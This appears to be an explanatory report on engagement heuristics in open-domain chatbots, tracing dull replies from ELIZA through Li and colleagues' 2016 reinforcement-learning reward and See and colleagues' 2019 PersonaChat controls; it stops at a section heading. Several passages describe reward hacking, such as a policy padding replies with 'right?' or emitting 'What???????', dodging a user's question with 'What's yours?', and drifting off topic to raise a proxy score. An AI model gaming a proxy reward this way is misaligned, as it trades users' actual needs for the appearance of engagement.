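# Engagement heuristics in open-domain chatbots: rewarding questions, penalising dull and repetitive replies, and the cost to quality

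## Open-domain chatbots, dull replies and the meaning of engagement

An open-domain chatbot is a program that converses on any subject, without a fixed task whose completion can be checked. Examples include XiaoIce, which Microsoft released in 2014, and the "socialbots" that university teams built for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for programs that can chat about sport, politics or films. Developers have long tried to make such programs more engaging with engagement heuristics, which are hand-written scoring rules such as a bonus for question marks or a penalty for stock phrases and for repeating an earlier reply. These rules are easy to write and compute. It is harder to establish whether they make conversations better, partly because it is unclear what "better" means when a conversation has no goal.

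Developers can optimise a ticket-booking bot to collect the necessary details and book the ticket in as few turns as possible, as Huang, Zhu and Gao (2019) explain in *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems*. For an open-domain bot, they name long-term user engagement as the goal, but admit that this is difficult to optimise because a bot might achieve it by entertaining people, recommending things or comforting them. Longer conversations also count against task bots but in favour of social chatbots. A survey by Gao, Galley and Li (2018), *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, lists turns per session as a quantity to minimise for question-answering and task bots and to maximise for social chatbots. Patlan, Tripathi and Korde (2021), in *A Review of Dialogue Systems*, describe the same reversal in rewards, with a form-filling system losing points for each extra question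 and a conversational system gaining them for longer exchanges.

### ELIZA

The idea of using rules to keep a conversation going is much older than neural networks. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program at MIT that answered typed sentences, most famously in the manner of a psychotherapist. The program scanned the user's sentence for keywords and picked the highest-ranked one. A template attached to that keyword split the sentence into parts, and a second rule reassembled some of them into a new sentence. Any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" could come back as "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH meant.

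When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA fell back on a remark such as "Please go on", or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum explains that the program avoided repetition by cycling through all the replies attached to a template before reusing any of them. ELIZA therefore already had rules for asking questions and avoiding repetition. But its fallback remarks were what later developers would call dull replies, generic answers that fit almost any message and add nothing.

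Much of ELIZA's apparent understanding came from its role as a therapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The user supplies the understanding that the program lacks. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a machine, and never set out to build a chatbot. Shrager also quotes Weizenbaum's later comparison with cocktail parties, where people who haven't really followed a remark can still give a fitting response and keep the conversation going for quite a while.

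The published conversation seems to be a fair record of what the program could do. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) got the original code running again and, with the 1966 script, reproduced the conversation except in two places. Weizenbaum was unimpressed by the program's ability to keep a conversation going. He wrote that the crucial test of understanding is "not the subject's ability to continue a conversation" but the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one hears.

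### Why the likeliest reply is so often "I don't know"

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's stock remarks by hand, whereas those of the mid-2010s neural chatbots were an unintended result of how the systems were trained and how they selected words.

Such a model takes a message and assigns a probability to every possible next word of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its word probabilities. Training adjusts the model to make the replies people gave in millions of film subtitles or tweets more probable. A step called decoding then turns the probabilities into a reply, and the usual method was to search for the most likely reply.

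Suppose one person in ten answers any message with "I don't know", and the specific replies share the other 90 per cent equally. Suppose the model has learned these proportions perfectly.

| Message | Number of specific replies | Probability of each | Probability of "I don't know" | Likeliest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 1 | 90% | 10% | "Paris" |
| Tea or coffee? | 2 | 45% | 10% | "Tea" or "Coffee" |
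| How old are you? | 60 | 1.5% | 10% | "I don't know" |
| What did you do at the weekend? | 900 | 0.1% | 10% | "I don't know" |

After the weekend question, the model correctly gives 90 per cent of the probability to specific replies, but each one gets only a small share, and decoding picks the single most probable reply. In general, if the generic reply has probability *g* and *K* specific replies share the rest equally, decoding picks the generic one whenever *K* is greater than (1 − *g*)/*g*. Ten specific replies are enough when *g* is 10 per cent, and a hundred are enough when it is 1 per cent.

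Real models behaved much like this. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines. "I don't know" appeared in only 0.45 per cent of the sentences in their subtitle data, though that is still a high rate for one phrase. Given "How old are you?", the model ranked "I don't know" first, with an average log-probability of −0.79 (closer to zero is more likely). "Twenty-five.", another candidate, scored −1.64.

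The same kind of model did well at translation, so the architecture alone can't explain the dull replies. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, trace the difference to the data. People might answer "I would add Metropolis to the list" by praising the film, discussing its director or asking whether it comes from a book, whereas two French translations of the sentence are nearly identical. In their derivation, the probability a model can give any one true reply shrinks as the number of different true replies grows, which is the effect of *K* in the table.

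*Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020), however, found that reasonable baseline models ranked "I don't know" above the real reply most of the time, but that tuning the training settings cut this to under 5 per cent of cases. This suggests that models do tend towards dull replies, but much less when well tuned, and that some hand-written rules were compensating for a fault that better training could have reduced. Better tuning still doesn't justify always choosing the most likely reply. The survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) notes that human text is on average less probable, word for word, than text by language models.

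### Where a heuristic can act

A developer who wants fewer dull replies or more questions can apply a scoring rule during training, during decoding, or after the model has generated several candidate replies.

Using the rule in training usually means reinforcement learning, in which a system tries outputs and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. The score is called the reward, and the system is called the policy, which can be seen as a probability distribution over possible replies to a given message. If the reward is 1 for a reply with a question mark and 0 for any other, training makes replies with question marks more probable. After many rounds the model asks questions far more often, and it keeps doing so when the rule is no longer running. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) built an early reward of this kind for open-domain chat in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue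 Generation*. It favoured replies that were easy to answer and not repetitive.

During decoding, the rule leaves the model alone and changes the scores of words while the reply is taking shape. It can be as crude as a bonus for every word on a list of question words. Li, Galley and colleagues used something subtler and subtracted a penalty for replies that are probable whatever the message:

score = log *p*(reply given message) − λ log *p*(reply)

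The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, "I don't know" scores zero as a reply to the weekend question, because its probability is 10 per cent both after that message and overall, so the two terms cancel. "I went sailing" has a probability of only 0.1 per cent after the message, but if its overall probability is 0.001 per cent, the message has made it 100 times more likely. It then scores log 100, about 4.6, and ranks higher. In practice the penalty also lowered the scores of ordinary fluent language and produced ungrammatical sentences, so the researchers applied it only to the first few words of each reply.

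The remaining option is to let the model write a list of complete replies, score each one and send the best. Li, Galley and colleagues tried this as well, scoring each reply partly by how well a second model could predict the original message from it. A reader can guess from "Twenty-five" that someone asked about age, while "I don't know" could follow almost anything. On Twitter data, the variety of word pairs (distinct pairs divided by total words) rose from 0.107 to 0.270. But choosing from a list can't improve the replies on it, and those were rather bland. Gao and colleagues conclude that such re-scoring often reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

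Rules applied after training have a practical advantage because a developer can change their strength or switch them off without retraining the model. The effects of a reward used in training, including those of any mistakes in it, become part of the model.

A heuristic is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Rewarding question marks, for example, is meant to reward interest in the other person. The rule looks sensible because the two usually go together in human conversation, but it doesn't ensure that they still do once a system starts searching for high scores. A policy that earns a point per question mark could learn to add "right?" to every statement. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The harder the system searches, the more likely it is to find such replies.

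The same failure can occur on a small scale without any training. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues weighted question words and the question mark during decoding. A positive weight could produce "What???????", while a negative weight, meant to discourage questions, could suppress harmless statements like "I'm learning how to knit", which contains the question word "how". Designers can try to anticipate such results, which follow the rule as written. The 2016 reward, for example, included a separate term for coherence because highly rewarded replies might otherwise be ungrammatical or irrelevant.

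### Engagement, engagingness and helpfulness

So far this report has used "engaging" to mean several different things, and research papers often use the word just as loosely. *Predictive Engagement* (2019), for instance, defines engagement as a user's inclination to continue interacting, but uses scores from 0 to 5 that people gave to whole conversations. It helps to distinguish three terms.

Engagement means how long users talk, how much they type and whether they come back. Someone who chats with a companion app for an hour every evening shows high engagement, whatever they think of the app.

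Engagingness is how enjoyable users or judges rate a conversation. In ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition, judges answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. A judge could give a 4 after a few minutes and never talk to the bot again, so a bot can score high on engagingness with very little engagement.

Helpfulness is how well a reply serves what the user wanted or needed, whether or not the conversation continues. If a user asks how long to roast a chicken of a given weight, gets a complete answer and leaves after one message, the conversation scores near the bottom on turns per session even though the reply was about as helpful as it could be.

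Ratings of engagingness aren't a neutral check on the heuristics either. The rater instructions in *EnDex* (2022), a project on measuring engagingness automatically, list "asking good questions" as one sign of an engaged reply and generic replies as one sign of the opposite. A chatbot rewarded for asking questions and penalised for stock phrases would do well on such a test partly because the raters had been told to look for those things.

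The best early evidence of how closely the measures track each other comes from the Alexa Prize, where users rated from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with the same socialbot again. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) used the number of turns and duration as proxies for engagement and found a correlation of 0.81 between median duration and user ratings. They recognised that a conversation can also gain turns because the bot keeps misunderstanding its user, but they judged this effect negligible based on a random sample of conversations.

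The correlation is strong, but it uses a median for each bot, so it shows only that bots with longer conversations tended to get better ratings. It doesn't show that lengthening a particular bot's conversations would make people like it more. Ratings of individual conversations were also much harder to predict. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a model on about 60,000 conversations, using duration, number of turns, the words exchanged and a few other features, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.35. Asking users about talking to the bot again also reveals little about whether they got what they needed.

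*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), from the chatbot company Chai, nevertheless assumes that captivated users talk for longer and return more often. A version of this assumption could reasonably hold over long periods. XiaoIce had more than 230 skills, most of them for answering questions or completing tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these can shorten conversations in the short term, but argue that they also make XiaoIce a more trustworthy assistant, which strengthens the user's bond with it in the long run. If that is right, rewarding a chatbot when users return might encourage helpfulness, even though rewarding it for more turns discourages it. But people also return to things out of habit, or because something was held back the last time.

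Engagement is much easier to count than engagingness or helpfulness, so developers are most tempted to try to increase it. Evaluating a rule that raises engagement therefore requires finding out when it also raises the other two and when it lowers them.

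## The 2016 reward for easy-to-answer, non-repetitive replies

Jiwei Li, a doctoral student at Stanford, led both the 2015 work on scoring replies during decoding and the 2016 work that turned engagement heuristics into a reward for reinforcement learning. The 2016 work started its policy from a model trained on the 2015 score, and one of its three reward terms is nearly the same formula as that score.

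### Choosing replies that predict the message

The 2015 method rests on mutual information, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a message and a reply it is

log [ *p*(message and reply) / ( *p*(message) × *p*(reply) ) ]

The formula simplifies to log *p*(reply given message) − log *p*(reply), which is the penalty score introduced earlier with λ = 1. Bayes' theorem, which links the probability of a reply given a message to that of the message given the reply, allows a second version:

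score = (1 − λ) log *p*(reply given message) + λ log *p*(message given reply)

The re-ranking described earlier uses this score. Li and colleagues trained the second model, which predicts the message from the reply, on the same conversations with the messages and replies swapped. This backward model can score only complete replies, so a search that builds a reply word by word can't use it.

On film subtitles, four stock phrases, including "Oh my god" and "I don't know what you are talking about", made up 32 per cent of the ordinary model's replies. On Twitter data, judges tended to prefer the re-ranked replies to the ordinary ones, but they had also been told to favour specific replies over generic ones.

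Re-ranking still treats each reply in isolation. In 2016, Li and colleagues let two copies of the mutual-information model talk to each other. Asked "How old are you?", one copy answered "I'm 16." The other replied "16?" The first then said "I don't know what you are talking about", and the second answered "You don't know what you are saying". The two copies kept repeating those last two lines to each other.

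The 2016 paper blames the conversation's failure on the reply "I'm 16.", which is informative and coherent but gives the other speaker no way to continue. This diagnosis is debatable, because most people could think of something to say to a 16-year-old. In the dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Li instead blames the first "I don't know what you are talking about". If that is the real fault, understanding the previous reply mattered more than making it more inviting, whereas the 2016 reward mostly targets how inviting a reply is.

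### The three reward terms

In *Neural Dialogue Generation*, a set of lecture slides, Li (2016) showed why banning stock phrases, the simplest remedy, fails, and concluded that "Rules don't work !!" A rule that blocks "I don't know" misses "I don't know!!!", "I don't have a clue" and "I don't have the foggiest idea what you are talking about".

The 2016 reward nevertheless uses a hand-written list of eight dull phrases, among them "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about". But it doesn't ban them. It lowers the score of any reply that is likely to provoke one of them from the other speaker. The paper calls this term ease of answering:

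*r*₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/*n*ₛ) log *p*(*s* given *a*)

Here *a* is the candidate reply, *s* is one of the eight phrases and *n*ₛ is the number of words in that phrase. The term *p*(*s* given *a*) is the probability that the ordinary subtitle model answers *a* with *s*. Σ sums over all eight phrases, and the factor 1/8 turns the sum into an average. Dividing by *n*ₛ corrects for length, since longer phrases are less probable simply because they contain more words. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the minus sign makes *r*₁ positive, and *r*₁ grows as the dull phrases become less likely.

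Eight phrases can't cover every dull answer. Li and colleagues argue that the model represents similar sentences with similar vectors (lists of numbers), so a reply that doesn't lead to the listed phrases probably won't lead to their variants either. This is plausible, but a bigger limitation is that the listener in the formula is the ordinary model, which tends to output "I don't know" in response to almost anything. The term therefore predicts that model's response, which might be quite different from a person's.

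The second term, information flow, penalises a speaker for repeating itself:

*r*₂ = −log cos(*h*(*b*), *h*(*a*))

Here *b* is the same speaker's previous turn, and *h*(*b*) and *h*(*a*) are the vectors the model computes for the two turns. The cosine measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. If they point in exactly the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the reward is 0. A cosine of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 2.3. The reward keeps rising as the turns become less alike, so it favours changing the subject as well as avoiding repetition. The formula is undefined for cosines of zero or below, so any implementation needs a separate rule for them.

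Neither term checks whether the reply makes sense. That is the job of the third, semantic coherence:

*r*₃ = (1/*n*ₐ) log *p*(*a* given *b* and *m*) + (1/*n*ₘ) log *p*back(*m* given *a*)

The message *m* is the other speaker's latest turn, *n*ₐ and *n*ₘ are the numbers of words in the reply and the message, and *p*back is the probability from the backward model. The first part is high when the reply is a likely continuation of the last two turns. The second is high when the message is easy to guess from the reply, as in the 2015 method. Both parts are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

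The total reward is a weighted sum:

*r* = 0.25 *r*₁ + 0.25 *r*₂ + 0.5 *r*₃

Coherence has a weight of one half, but its influence on a comparison can be larger or smaller because the three terms have different ranges. A term with a smaller weight can affect the result more if it varies more between the two candidates.

### How a question can beat a plain answer

Suppose the other speaker has just asked "How old are you?" and the policy is choosing between a plain answer and the same answer followed by a question. The numbers in this table are invented.

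| Term | Weight | "I'm 16." | "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering, *r*₁ | 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Information flow, *r*₂ | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Coherence, *r*₃ | 0.5 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| **Total reward** | | **−0.425** | **−0.325** |

An *r*₁ of 1.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 30 per cent for each word of the dull phrases, and 2.4 to about 9 per cent. The longer reply is less coherent, which lowers its total by 0.2, but easier to answer, which raises it by 0.3, so it scores higher. When the two candidates have the same information flow, the one with the added question scores higher whenever its gain in ease is more than twice its loss in coherence.

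The 2016 reward has no term that detects question marks, unlike the reward in the 2019 MIT Media Lab experiments. Questions score well because the subtitle model usually predicts an answer to them. Difficult questions should score lower, since "I have no idea" is a natural response to them. The reward therefore seems to favour questions that anyone could answer, and it doesn't measure whether the answer would interest either speaker.

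### Training with two simulated speakers

The ordinary model learned from about 80 million pairs of subtitle lines. Starting the main training from this model would have left the policy with little variety to learn from, because its replies were dull. Li and colleagues therefore first used the mutual-information score as a reward. After this stage, the model could produce high-scoring replies directly, without re-ranking a list.

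Two copies of this model then talked to each other, starting each conversation with a line from the subtitles. From 10 million messages, the researchers kept the 0.8 million least likely to get the reply "I don't know what you are talking about", because an opening such as "Why?" would have given the two copies nothing to discuss.

The copies took turns, and each based its reply on only the previous two turns. At every step the system sampled five candidate replies, adding random noise because the candidates otherwise differed in little more than punctuation or word endings. Training began with conversations of two turns and worked up to five. The researchers stopped there because five candidates at each of five turns already allow 3,125 different conversations from one opening line.

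The value of a reply also depended on what came after it:

value of a reply = its own reward + 0.99 × expected value of the other speaker's next reply

The value of the next reply includes the value of the reply after it, and so on to the end of the simulation. "Why are you asking?" is therefore credited with part of the reward for the answer it prompts, such as "I thought you were 12", and for the turn after that. The factor of 0.99 discounts later rewards only slightly, so a reward four turns later still counts for 96 per cent of its value.

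The main advance over re-ranking is that training can favour a slightly worse reply that leads to a better conversation. But both speakers run on the same policy, so each learns to keep a copy of itself talking. No person took part in the conversations, and the method depends on the assumption that whatever helps the copy continue will also help a user.

### Longer and more varied conversations

Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 opening messages, again with two copies of each model talking to each other.

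| Model | Average simulated turns | Different words per 1,000 words | Different word pairs per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2.68 | 6.2 | 15 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 11 | 31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.48 | 17 | 41 |

The final model's conversations were 1.80 turns longer than the ordinary model's. The mutual-information method, which has no reward for ease of answering or information flow, accounts for 0.72 of those turns, or 40 per cent of the gain. Most of the gain in variety, measured by different word pairs, came before the new reward was added.

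The replies also became less like the ones people had actually given. On BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording between a generated reply and a real one, the final model scored 1.28, below the mutual-information model's 1.44 but above the ordinary model's 1.17. This is only weak evidence of lower quality, since a good reply can share no words with the one in the film, and the researchers preferred not to rely on the measure.

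Human judges compared the final model with the mutual-information model in three ways. They saw 500 pairs of single replies and said which was better, saw another sample of 500 and said which was easier to respond to, and compared 200 pairs of simulated five-turn conversations. Three judges assessed each item. *Teaching Machines to Converse* gives the results as shares of judgments:

| Comparison | Final model wins | Final model loses | Tie |
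|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of answering a single reply | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a whole conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The judges clearly preferred the final model's conversations, but its individual replies were hardly better. Li and colleagues expected this because they trained the model to maximise reward over several turns, not to give the best next reply. The ease-of-answering result confirms that *r*₁ measured something people also notice, even though it used a model as the listener.

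The size of the preference for whole conversations is less certain than its direction. The paper also reports mean differences in score of 0.02 for single replies (95 per cent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.05), 0.12 for ease of answering and 0.17 for whole conversations. If a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, the 72 per cent of wins and 12 per cent of losses for whole conversations would give a difference of 0.60 rather than 0.17, so the percentages and the mean differences can't both come from that scoring.

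Another, less flattering explanation for the 72 per cent is that the judges may have been choosing between a conversation that had broken down and one that hadn't yet. The mutual-information model's conversations lasted only 3.40 turns on average before they became dull or repetitive, but the judges read five turns. Many of its transcripts must therefore have included the breakdown, perhaps with two speakers repeatedly saying "See you later".

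The raters only read the simulated conversations, so they gave a kind of engagingness rating. The experiment didn't measure user engagement, because nobody talked to the bot. It didn't measure helpfulness either, because neither simulated speaker had a task for the other to help with.

### A partly circular measure of length

Li and colleagues ended a simulated conversation when a speaker used one of eight dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80 per cent of their words.

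Both conditions closely match the reward. The first uses what appears to be the same list of phrases that *r*₁ taught the policy to avoid provoking, and the second detects the kind of repetition that *r*₂ penalised. A model trained this way should produce longer conversations under these rules even if they are otherwise no better. Li's 2016 slides had listed the number of turns before a dull response as a possible reward, but the published experiment used it as a test.

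The circularity is only partial, because a high reward during training didn't guarantee longer conversations on new opening lines, and the judges' views on ease of answering don't depend on the phrase list. Still, the length figures mostly show that the training worked as designed and are weak evidence that the design was right.

The improvement was modest even by this measure. In the trained model's version of the conversation about age, "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" is followed by "I thought you were 12" and "What made you think so?" The next line is "I don't know what you are talking about", and the conversation falls into the same loop as before. Li showed students a near-identical example with the comment "Survive 4 turns !!", under the heading "Keep your expectation low".

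Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018) reproduced the gain in simulated length in *Exploring Implicit Feedback for Open Domain Conversation Generation*, which used the 2016 model as a baseline with the same kind of stopping rule. On film subtitles, the 2016 model averaged 4.38 turns against 2.39 for an ordinary model, very close to the original result. On Twitter data, the averages were 7.32 and 5.82, a much smaller proportional gain. The ordinary model trained on tweets averaged more turns than the 2016 model trained on subtitles, so the choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as the reward. Zhang and colleagues also compared the 2016 reward with their own, which was based on sentiment, stance and signs of stalemate. The 2016 reward added more simulated turns, while theirs produced longer and more varied replies.

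In *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, Xu, Wu and Wu (2018) rebuilt the 2016 model using conversations from a Chinese web forum and compared it with their own model, which first chose what kind of turn to make, such as a question on the current subject or a statement on a new one. Five human testers each held 100 conversations with each bot. A conversation ended when the tester thought it couldn't continue or the bot repeated itself.

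| Model | Turns with a copy of itself | Turns with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 reward | 4.36 | 4.54 |
| Xu and colleagues' model | 7.87 | 5.58 |

The new model's lead shrank from 3.51 turns in simulation to 1.04 with people. Simulated length can greatly exaggerate the difference between two bots, although here it ranked them correctly. The 2016 model's conversations were about as long with people as with its copy. But Xu and colleagues didn't include an ordinary model in this part of the experiment, so the results don't show whether the 2016 reward lengthened conversations with people.

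The ratings of single replies are more encouraging. Judges considered 14.2 per cent of the 2016 model's replies informative and interesting, against 4.4 per cent for an ordinary model, and 39.3 per cent irrelevant or broken, against 47.8 per cent. However, a model with a different architecture and no such reward did better on both measures, with 18.0 and 34.9 per cent.

### Questions, loops and changes of subject

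Li and colleagues noticed that the trained model tended to end its turn with a question, handing the conversation back to the user. Some of these questions improved on the older model's replies. To "We'd have to talk to him", the older model replied "I mean, he's a good guy", while the new one asked "About what?" Other questions were easier to answer than the older model's replies but evaded what the user had asked. Asked for its full name, the older model said "I have no idea" and the new one said "What's yours?"

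The model's better replies weren't all questions. When asked "Do you play football?", it answered "Yes. I love football!", while the older model only said no. The новая reply gives the other speaker something to respond to, which is closer to the purpose of the ease term than a reflexive question is.

Some evidence suggests that questions keep people talking. Xu and colleagues labelled 500 human conversations from the forum and found that stretches on one subject lasted 3.92 turns on average if they contained a question and 2.95 if they didn't. However, longer stretches have more turns in which a question could occur, which could partly explain the difference. An experiment that varied how often a bot asked its human partners questions, as the 2019 PersonaChat study did, would be needed to separate the two explanations. Some questions are also dull. The eight dull replies that Xu and colleagues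 chose from the most frequent ones on the forum included "Are you a man or a woman?"

Questions could also keep a conversation going in circles. In one simulated exchange, the first speaker asks the second's name, and the second answers "Daniel". The first asks "How old are you?" and the second replies "Twelve. What's your name?" The first also answers "Daniel". When asked its age, it says it is twelve too and asks the second speaker's name, which restarts the cycle.

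None of the reward's three terms penalises this loop. Each question is easy to answer, so *r*₁ is high, and each reply fits the line before it, so *r*₃ is high too. The term *r*₂ compares a turn only with the same speaker's previous turn, but here each speaker rotates through three different lines. The stopping rule makes the same comparison, so it also misses the loop. A conversation like this could run to the experiment's length limit, which was less than eight turns, and count as one of the most successful. Li and colleagues had set the limit partly to reduce the risk of circular conversations.

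The third fault they found was that the model sometimes moved to a less relevant topic. They attribute this to a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition that is visible in the formulas. A new topic makes a turn less similar to the previous one, which raises *r*₂. If *r*₂ rises by more than twice the drop in the coherence score, the total reward goes up.

Xu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they rewarded conversation length directly. Their reward weighted expected length at 0.67 and relevance at 0.33. After reinforcement learning, the share of simulated conversations with at least one change of subject rose from 65.4 to 94.4 per cent, and conversations with people grew from 5.24 to 5.58 turns. The share of replies that judges found informative and interesting rose from 24.4 to 27.3 per cent, but the share they found irrelevant or broken rose more, from 27.9 to 34.1 per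 cent.

### Replacing the written reward with a learned one

Li and colleagues acknowledged that a hand-written reward like theirs "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation" and that the system should ideally receive rewards from real people. *Teaching Machines to Converse* adds that human rewards are expensive and hard to collect at scale.

Li, Monroe and colleagues next replaced the three terms with a second model, which they trained to tell human replies from machine-generated ones (*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, 2017). The chatbot's reward was this model's estimate of the probability that a person had written the reply. In principle, this reward covers anything that distinguishes human conversation, including qualities nobody had thought to write down.

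The system still used hand-written rules to favour variety and discourage repetition, but in data preparation and decoding instead of the reward. The researchers removed training examples with replies of fewer than five words, reduced the influence of generic replies on training, and, during decoding, penalised words that had already appeared in the reply. They report that this penalty dramatically reduced replies such as "no. no. no. no. no."

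In *Dialogue Generation*, Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018) argue that hand-written rewards take a lot of work to maintain, transfer poorly to other domains and become less accurate as the context of a conversation grows more complex. They also criticise the learned reward of 2017, which could be sparse and unstable. A policy trained on it could get stuck giving the same reply whatever the user wrote.

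## The 2019 PersonaChat study of questions, repetition and specificity

The 2016 experiment trained its policy on simulated conversations, so it couldn't show how often people want a chatbot to ask questions. See and colleagues tested this by building chatbots whose rates of questions, repetition and unusual words they could set in advance, then having crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) talk to each version and rate it. They chose every setting by hand instead of using reinforcement learning, which the MIT Media Lab used the same year to train a policy with a reward for questions.

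### Strangers with invented lives

The conversations followed the PersonaChat task, which *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018) introduced. For that paper, crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five sentences each. Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing a persona, and produced 10,907 conversations. One persona includes the lines "I have went to Mexico 4 times this year" and "I hate Mexican food". Both partners had instructions to get to know each other, which matters for the results because asking questions is the obvious way to do that.

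The ConvAI2 contest used the same task. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports that the organisers first ranked 23 teams on automatic measures. One of these compared a bot's words with those of a real reply. They found that a bot that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" would have beaten every entrant on that measure. Crowdworkers then held 100 short conversations with each of six finalists. The winner, Lost in Conversation, averaged 3.11 out of 4 for enjoyment. The runner-up, Hugging Face, scored 2.68, and human partners scored 3.48.

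Hugging Face had led on all the automatic measures, so the organisers reread a sample of conversations from the top two bots without knowing which bot was which. A common complaint was that Hugging Face's bot "asked too many questions". In its 100 conversations, it opened a reply with a question word 107 times, compared with 12 times for human partners. Dinan and colleagues tentatively concluded that this had lowered its score. But the two bots differed in many other ways, so isolating the effect of questions required varying the question rate within a single model, as See and colleagues did.

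### Conditional training and weighted decoding

The model was trained first on 2.5 million Twitter messages and replies and then on PersonaChat. It generated replies by beam search, which extends several partial replies at once, 20 in this case, and keeps the most probable. Without added controls, the model asked a question in 81 per cent of its replies, against 29 per cent in the human data. Many of these questions were generic, such as "What music do you like?", and added to the dullness of its replies. About 47 per cent of its word pairs had already appeared in its earlier replies, compared with 5 per cent for people.

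See and colleagues used two methods of control. The first, conditional training, teaches the model to follow a setting. For questions, they sorted the training examples into 11 groups of equal size, numbered 0 to 10. In group 7, for example, 70 per cent of the replies contained a question mark. The model received the group number with each training example and learned to associate it with that proportion of questions. A developer who wants questions in 70 per cent of replies sets the number to 7 at the start of a conversation, and the model determines which replies contain them. On its own, this control raised the question rate from 1.4 per cent at setting 0 to 97.7 per cent at setting 10.

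The second method, weighted decoding, adds a bonus or penalty to each candidate word's score during decoding:

new score = score of the reply so far + log *p*(*w* given the reply so far and the conversation) + Σ *weight*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ(*w*)

Here *w* is a candidate for the next word, and *p* is the probability the model gives it. Each *f*ᵢ is a feature of the word that the developer wants to encourage or discourage, and Σ adds up the weighted features. One feature, used to reduce repetition, equals 1 if adding the word would complete a word pair from one of the bot's earlier replies, and 0 otherwise. A weight of −3.5 on this feature has the same effect as dividing the word's probability by about 33. A weight of minus infinity bans the word.

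For specificity, the feature measures how rare a word is:

IDF(*w*) = log(*R* / *c*)

NIDF(*w*) = (IDF(*w*) − lowest IDF) / (highest IDF − lowest IDF)

*R* is the number of replies in the data and *c* is the number that contain *w*. IDF stands for inverse document frequency. The second line rescales it to run from 0 for the most common word to 1 for the rarest. For example, if the most common word appears in half of 100,000 replies and the rarest appears in one, a word that appears in 1,000 replies has an NIDF of 0.36. A reply's specificity is the average NIDF of its words.

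In a blog post about the study, See gives the example of a bot that would normally say "I like watching movies" but says "I like watching sunrises" when rare words earn a bonus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "movies" has a probability of 20 per cent and an NIDF of 0.2, and "sunrises" has a probability of 2 per cent and an NIDF of 0.7. "Movies" is ten times as likely, so its log probability is higher by ln 10, or about 2.3. The difference in NIDF is 0.5, so the bonus favours "sunrises" by half the weight. "Sunrises" therefore scores higher once the weight exceeds about 4.6.

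This bonus closely resembles the 2015 penalty on replies that are probable whatever the message, but it works word by word. It has a similar weakness, since rare words don't necessarily make sense in a reply.

### Failures at the extremes, and a collision

When a user said they were studying law, the uncontrolled model replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a rare-word weight of 3, the model added "How long have you been studying?" At 7 it produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced a string of names and fragments of several languages. At a weight of 10, a word with an NIDF of 0.9 gains 8 points on a word with an NIDF of 0.1, enough to overcome a probability 3,000 times lower, so the model's own probabilities have little influence on which word is chosen.

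Weighting question words had similar effects, producing outputs such as "Who? When? How?" and "What???????". A fourth control, which favoured words related to the user's last message, turned an answer about coffee into a list of drinks.

Conditional training was safer than weighted decoding, because the model learned each setting from replies that people had written. In the published examples, its most specific reply to the law student was "That sounds like a rewarding career!" But it could learn only from what the data contained, and people rarely repeat themselves badly, so the model had too few examples to learn what to avoid. It also barely learned to stay related to the user's message. See and colleagues therefore used weighted decoding to control repetition and relatedness, and conditional training to control questions. They tried both methods for specificity.

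The rules also interfered with each other. At the highest question setting, 97.7 per cent of replies contained a question without the repetition penalty, but only 79.7 per cent did with it. Many questions begin with word pairs such as "do you" and "what is", and the penalty made the bot less likely to reuse a pair. The researchers then applied the penalty only when ranking finished candidate replies, not while the model was generating them. This raised the rate to 99.5 per cent, but it also raised the share of repeated word pairs from 1.3 to 7.6 per cent.

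Under conditional training, moving from the least to the most specific setting unintentionally cut the question rate from 49 to 8.5 per cent. A developer who adjusts one of these rules may change behaviour that another rule controls without noticing. See compares the manual tuning to QWOP, a very difficult computer game in which the player makes a runner move by controlling four parts of the legs separately.

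### What the judges preferred

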